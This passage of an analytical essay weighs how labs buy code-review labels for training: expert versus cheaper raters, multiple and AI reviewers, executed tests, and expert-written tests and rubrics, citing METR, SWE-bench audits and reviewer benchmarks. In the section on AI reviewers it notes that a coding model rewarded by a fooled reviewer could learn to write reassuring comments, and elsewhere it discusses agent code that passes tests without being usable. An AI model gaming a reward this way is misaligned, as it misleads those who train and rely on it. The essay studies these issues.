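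Measuring the outcome would be harder. If the experienced raters only made fewer random mistakes, the resulting models might differ by a point or two, and Plesner and colleagues couldn't reliably detect a difference that small with several training runs and 90 test problems. The comparison would need many more problems, including some that test for flaws the two groups are likely to judge differently, such as path checks that ignore symbolic links. It would also need to keep every rating, since a filter like NVIDIA's could delete the ratings where specialists disagree with the others.

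## Would more raters, automatic tests or AI reviewers help more than higher credentials?

A lab could use the $37,500 it saves by hiring less experienced raters to pay for several reviews of each program, tests that run the code, or AI reviewers that cost a few dollars per review, instead of buying extra labels.

### Several reviewers for each program

Suppose an expert has a 50% chance of finding a given bug and a less experienced reviewer has a 30% chance. If three of the less experienced reviewers work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7³, or about 34%. At least one of them therefore finds it about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the expert.

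Whether they are also the better buy depends on the price. Each less experienced reviewer multiplies the chance of a miss by 0.7 and each expert multiplies it by 0.5. The number of reviewers *n* who match one expert therefore satisfies

$$0.7^{\,n} = 0.5, \qquad n \approx 1.94$$

A lab should pay this expert up to 1.94 times as much. AfterQuery offers only 1.5 times as much in its "developer" listing as in its "college" listing, so the developers would be worth more than their extra pay if their detection rates differed this much. The evidence on titles and years of experience gives little reason to expect so large a difference.

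The calculation also assumes that the reviewers miss different bugs. If they all lack the same knowledge, some bugs are out of reach for every one of them. Let *s* be the share of bugs that they know enough to recognise, and *d* the share that each one finds. Then *n* reviewers together find

$$s\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{d}{s}\right)^{n}\right]$$

| Bugs the reviewers know enough to recognise | One reviewer finds | Three find | Ten find |
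|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 66% | 97% |
| 60% | 30% | 53% | 60% |
| 40% | 30% | 39% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A group of three reviewers does worse than the expert when the reviewers can recognise fewer than about 55% of the bugs. If nobody in a group knows about symbolic links, adding one person who does helps a lab more than adding seven who don't.

Adding more AI reviews caught few extra bugs in one study. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 proposed changes to open-source software, each with a bug that people had later confirmed. One OpenAI model found 65.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change went in. If three such reviews missed bugs independently, together they would find 96%. But when an agent merged three of the model's reviews into one, the merged review found only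 68.0%, and merging five raised that to 70.4%. Merging three reviews from different models did no better, at 66.8%. The merging agent may have thrown out some correct findings, but the reviews seem to have mostly missed the same bugs.

Combining several reviewers' reports also combines their false alarms. Suppose 40 of 100 programs contain a bug, and each reviewer, including the expert, wrongly reports a bug in 10% of the correct programs.

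| Who reviews, and what counts | Faulty programs caught (of 40) | Correct programs flagged (of 60) | Flagged programs that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One less experienced reviewer | 12 | 6 | 67% |
| Three, and any report counts | 26 | 16 | 62% |
| Three, and two have to agree | 9 | 2 | 84% |
| One expert | 20 | 6 | 77% |

Three reviewers under a majority rule catch fewer bugs than one of them would alone. A lab that wants to find subtle bugs should keep every report, even if only one reviewer made it, and then pay someone to check it, because checking a reported bug is easier than finding one.

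### Letting reviewers run the code

People often misjudge code they only read, so the website behind *BigCodeArena* also ran it. Users saw answers from two anonymous models, along with the web page, game or chart that each answer produced. They could interact with the results, edit the code and run it again before they voted. In one case, two models wrote a photo gallery. The code looked reasonable in both versions, but only one displayed a proper grid of pictures.

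The project tested whether AI judges predicted human votes better when they also saw the results of running the code, such as screenshots and error messages. Thirteen of 15 models did better. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, where guessing among the three options would give about 33%. The other two models got worse, one by more than ten points. Some of the gain was to be expected, because the human voters had seen the programs run too. The project didn't ask people to vote both with and without running the code, so it can't show how much running it improves human choices.

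*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test, because the right answers didn't depend on anyone's vote. For each of 310 competition-level programming problems, it paired a correct solution with a faulty one written by GPT-4. A judge built on GPT-4o picked the correct solution only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance, possibly because it favoured the style of a closely related model. Once it could run code, it was right 72% of the time. On simple problems, where good judges were already right more than 97% of the time, running code lowered accuracy by up to nine points. These are old models, and a current judge would probably need less help.

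Running a program exposes a bug only if the input triggers it, and Wen's students mostly tried easy inputs. A lab can address this by paying one person to write tests with difficult inputs, then running those tests on every answer.

### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests cost almost nothing to repeat, but code can pass them and still be unusable. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time. Researchers at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, then read 15 of the agent's changes and judged that none was ready to merge into the projects' code.

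Four of those 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and two had other problems such as brittle or long-winded code. One didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, compared with the 1.3 hours people had taken on the original tasks. Four is a tiny sample, and both projects have stricter standards than most company code has to meet.

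In a larger study, METR (2026) hired four maintainers from three well-known Python projects. Maintainers are the developers who decide what goes into a project. The four reviewed 296 changes written by AI, 265 of which had passed the automatic tests, and 47 changes written by people that the projects had accepted years before. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change.

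The maintainers would have merged only 68% of those human changes. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem. A current agent in a normal review would probably do better, because the newest model tested dated from late 2025 and none of the agents could revise its work after feedback as a human contributor would.

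Being a maintainer is probably the best credential for judging changes to a project, yet these maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their own projects had already accepted. On average, they rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so they weren't far from accepting the ones they turned down. A lab that collects only a yes or no from one expert wouldn't learn how close the work was. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, which avoids the incentive to rush that comes with a fixed fee.

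### How good AI reviewers are now

AI reviewers have improved so quickly that OpenAI's 2024 results don't tell us much about current ones. On the 1,000 changes that Yang and colleagues assembled, Claude Opus 4.6 found 47.7% of the bugs, and Claude Opus 5, released about five months later, found 71.9%. A bug counted as found only if it was among the reviewer's five most serious comments. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost $2.97, so $10,000 would buy either about 3,400 reviews or 200 hours of an engineer's time at $50 an hour.

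The researchers chose half of the bugs from those human reviewers had caught and half from those people noticed only after the change was merged, so human reviewers score 50% by design. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Using both would catch all of the first group and 64.2% of the second, or 82.1% overall. That is a much bigger gain than the researchers got by adding more AI reviews, presumably because people and models overlook different things. The human reviewers were contributors who knew their projects, so a contract rater would probably add less.

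The reviewers' scores fell by as much as 25.5% on two huge codebases belonging to a large company. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Across the open-source runs, the agents opened the file containing the bug 96% of the time but diagnosed the bug only 56% of the time. They ran code in just 8% of their steps.

In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the code was meant to do. A coding model trained on rewards from such a reviewer could learn to write reassuring comments.

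AI reviewers score lower on other benchmarks. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 changes with a known defect, and the best found about a third of the defects. They used older models, such as GPT-5.2, and simpler agents, and every defect had already escaped human review. Of the comments Google's Gemini Code Assist made, 78% were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects, so a lab can't judge a reviewer by whether its comments seem helpful. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that AI tools raised about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised.

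None of these figures measures false alarms, and the evidence on those is thin. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers marked fewer than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. Engineers may ignore a wrong comment without marking it, so the real rate could be higher. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) checked 1,987 substantive comments from reviews of instruction files for coding agents and confirmed that 25, or 1.3%, were false. Such files are mostly prose, so reviewers of ordinary code may well make more mistakes.

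Developers are less impressed by AI reviewers than Anthropic's figure suggests. They adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those made by people, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026). Some of the ignored suggestions may have been correct but trivial. Adopted AI suggestions increased the length and complexity of code more than adopted human ones did. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% of developers said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time.

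Even so, without an AI reviewer, code changes often get no real review. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reports that the share of Anthropic's code changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted its AI reviewer.

For training data, the bigger concern is that the reviewer may miss the same errors as the coding model. OpenAI's reviewer checks all the company's internal code changes, and Trębacz and colleagues say it is part of the same Codex model that writes code. They also found that it reviews much better when it can see the whole codebase, not just the changed lines. A lab could give its human raters the same access.

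### Paying experts to write tests and rubrics

Vendors such as Snorkel, Mercor and Surge increasingly pay engineers to write the problems, tests and rubrics used to grade a model, rather than to grade its answers directly.

Paying more for credentials is easier to justify for writing tests than for rating answers, because a lab can reuse a test. Suppose a test takes an hour to write and the lab uses it to grade 1,000 answers. The test costs 15 cents per answer if the engineer earns $150 an hour, and 5 cents if the engineer earns $50. If the more expensive engineer writes even slightly better tests, the extra 10 cents is easily worth paying. But the lab also repeats any mistake in the test across all 1,000 answers.

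SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it is to remove such mistakes. The original SWE-bench gave models real problems from 12 open-source Python projects and graded their solutions with the tests developers had written for the real fixes. By 2024, OpenAI had noticed that some problems were nearly impossible to solve because the description left out something essential or the tests rejected valid solutions.

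OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company had 93 developers with Python experience check the benchmark's problems. Applicants also had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. The developers didn't necessarily know the projects but had time to get familiar with them. OpenAI had three developers label each of 1,699 problems, scoring the description and the tests from 0 (fine) to 3 (unusable).

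OpenAI used the most severe of the three scores, so a single developer could remove a problem. OpenAI accepted that this "any report counts" rule would discard some good problems. The developers flagged 38.3% of the descriptions and 61.1% of the tests. In all, OpenAI rejected 68.3% of the problems and built the new benchmark from 500 of the rest.

Labs then used SWE-bench Verified for a year and a half as a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

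- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a solution that called it anything else failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.
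- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% flaw rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems are perfect, the 82 flawed ones make up 16% of the 500, and each had passed review by three qualified developers. The later reviewers had a useful clue because they knew which problems the model had failed. There were also twice as many of them per problem, so we can't tell from the audit whether they were individually better.

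OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, while the engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

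The two groups differed most over tests weak enough to pass an incomplete solution. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and the researcher. In training, weak tests produce false approvals, which the experiments with faulty checkers suggest are the more harmful mistake. There was no answer key, so the engineers may have been too strict, but the difference is at least a sign that people notice gaps in tests that AI agents miss.

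No one seems to have compared tests written by engineers with different credentials, so it's unclear whether better credentials produce better tests. The SWE-bench cases suggest that knowing the code isn't enough. The projects' own developers wrote the original tests to confirm one particular fix, not to judge a stranger's solution. Writing a test that accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one is a separate skill. A vendor could measure it by running each applicant's tests on solutions already known to be right or wrong.

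Rubrics are harder to check this way because many of their criteria are matters of judgement. They also depend on what the grader knows. A criterion such as "handles file paths safely" doesn't help a grader who doesn't know about symbolic links, just as security checklists added little for reviewers already told to look for flaws. An expert can write the missing knowledge into the rubric, for instance by asking whether the code resolves links before it checks the path, so that anyone, including a model, can apply the rubric.

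OpenAI gives another reason to pay experts to write new tasks. Every leading model it examined had memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified, sometimes including the exact fix, because the problems came from public code. OpenAI recommends having specialists write private tasks and trained reviewers grade the solutions, although it admits that this takes a lot of resources.

### Where experts are hard to replace

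Maintainability is the clearest case for keeping experts. Tests hardly measure it, and METR's maintainers rejected working code because it was hard to maintain. In the data Yang and colleagues analysed, the odds of catching a maintainability problem were about 2.7 times as high for human reviewers as for AI ones, after adjusting for other differences. AI reviewers were better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. A lab that pays senior engineers to look for crashes while a model comments on structure may therefore get better feedback by swapping the two jobs.

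Design decisions raise a similar problem over a longer period. Whether a new feature belongs in an existing module or needs its own may not matter until someone has to change it a year later. No test can check that when a model writes the code. Long experience of maintaining code may also help raters judge these decisions, but none of the experiments on experience has followed code for long enough to find out.

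Experts are also needed to check the AI reviewers, much as contractors working with OpenAI's critic helped mostly by deleting its bad comments. Checking a random sample takes less of their time than reviewing everything. A lab that expects about 10% of an AI reviewer's reports to be false would need to check about 384 of them to estimate the rate to within three percentage points. At ten minutes each, that is 64 hours, or $9,600 at $150 an hour, however many thousands of reports the AI has written.

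One expert per report may not be enough. When Pereira and colleagues had three expert developers label 60 of an AI reviewer's outputs, agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. A model agreed with the majority 71.7% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another.

Checking the AI reviewer's bug reports reveals only its false alarms. To measure what it misses, the lab needs to learn of bugs from another source, such as customers who report them months later or experts who insert them, as in OpenAI's experiment.
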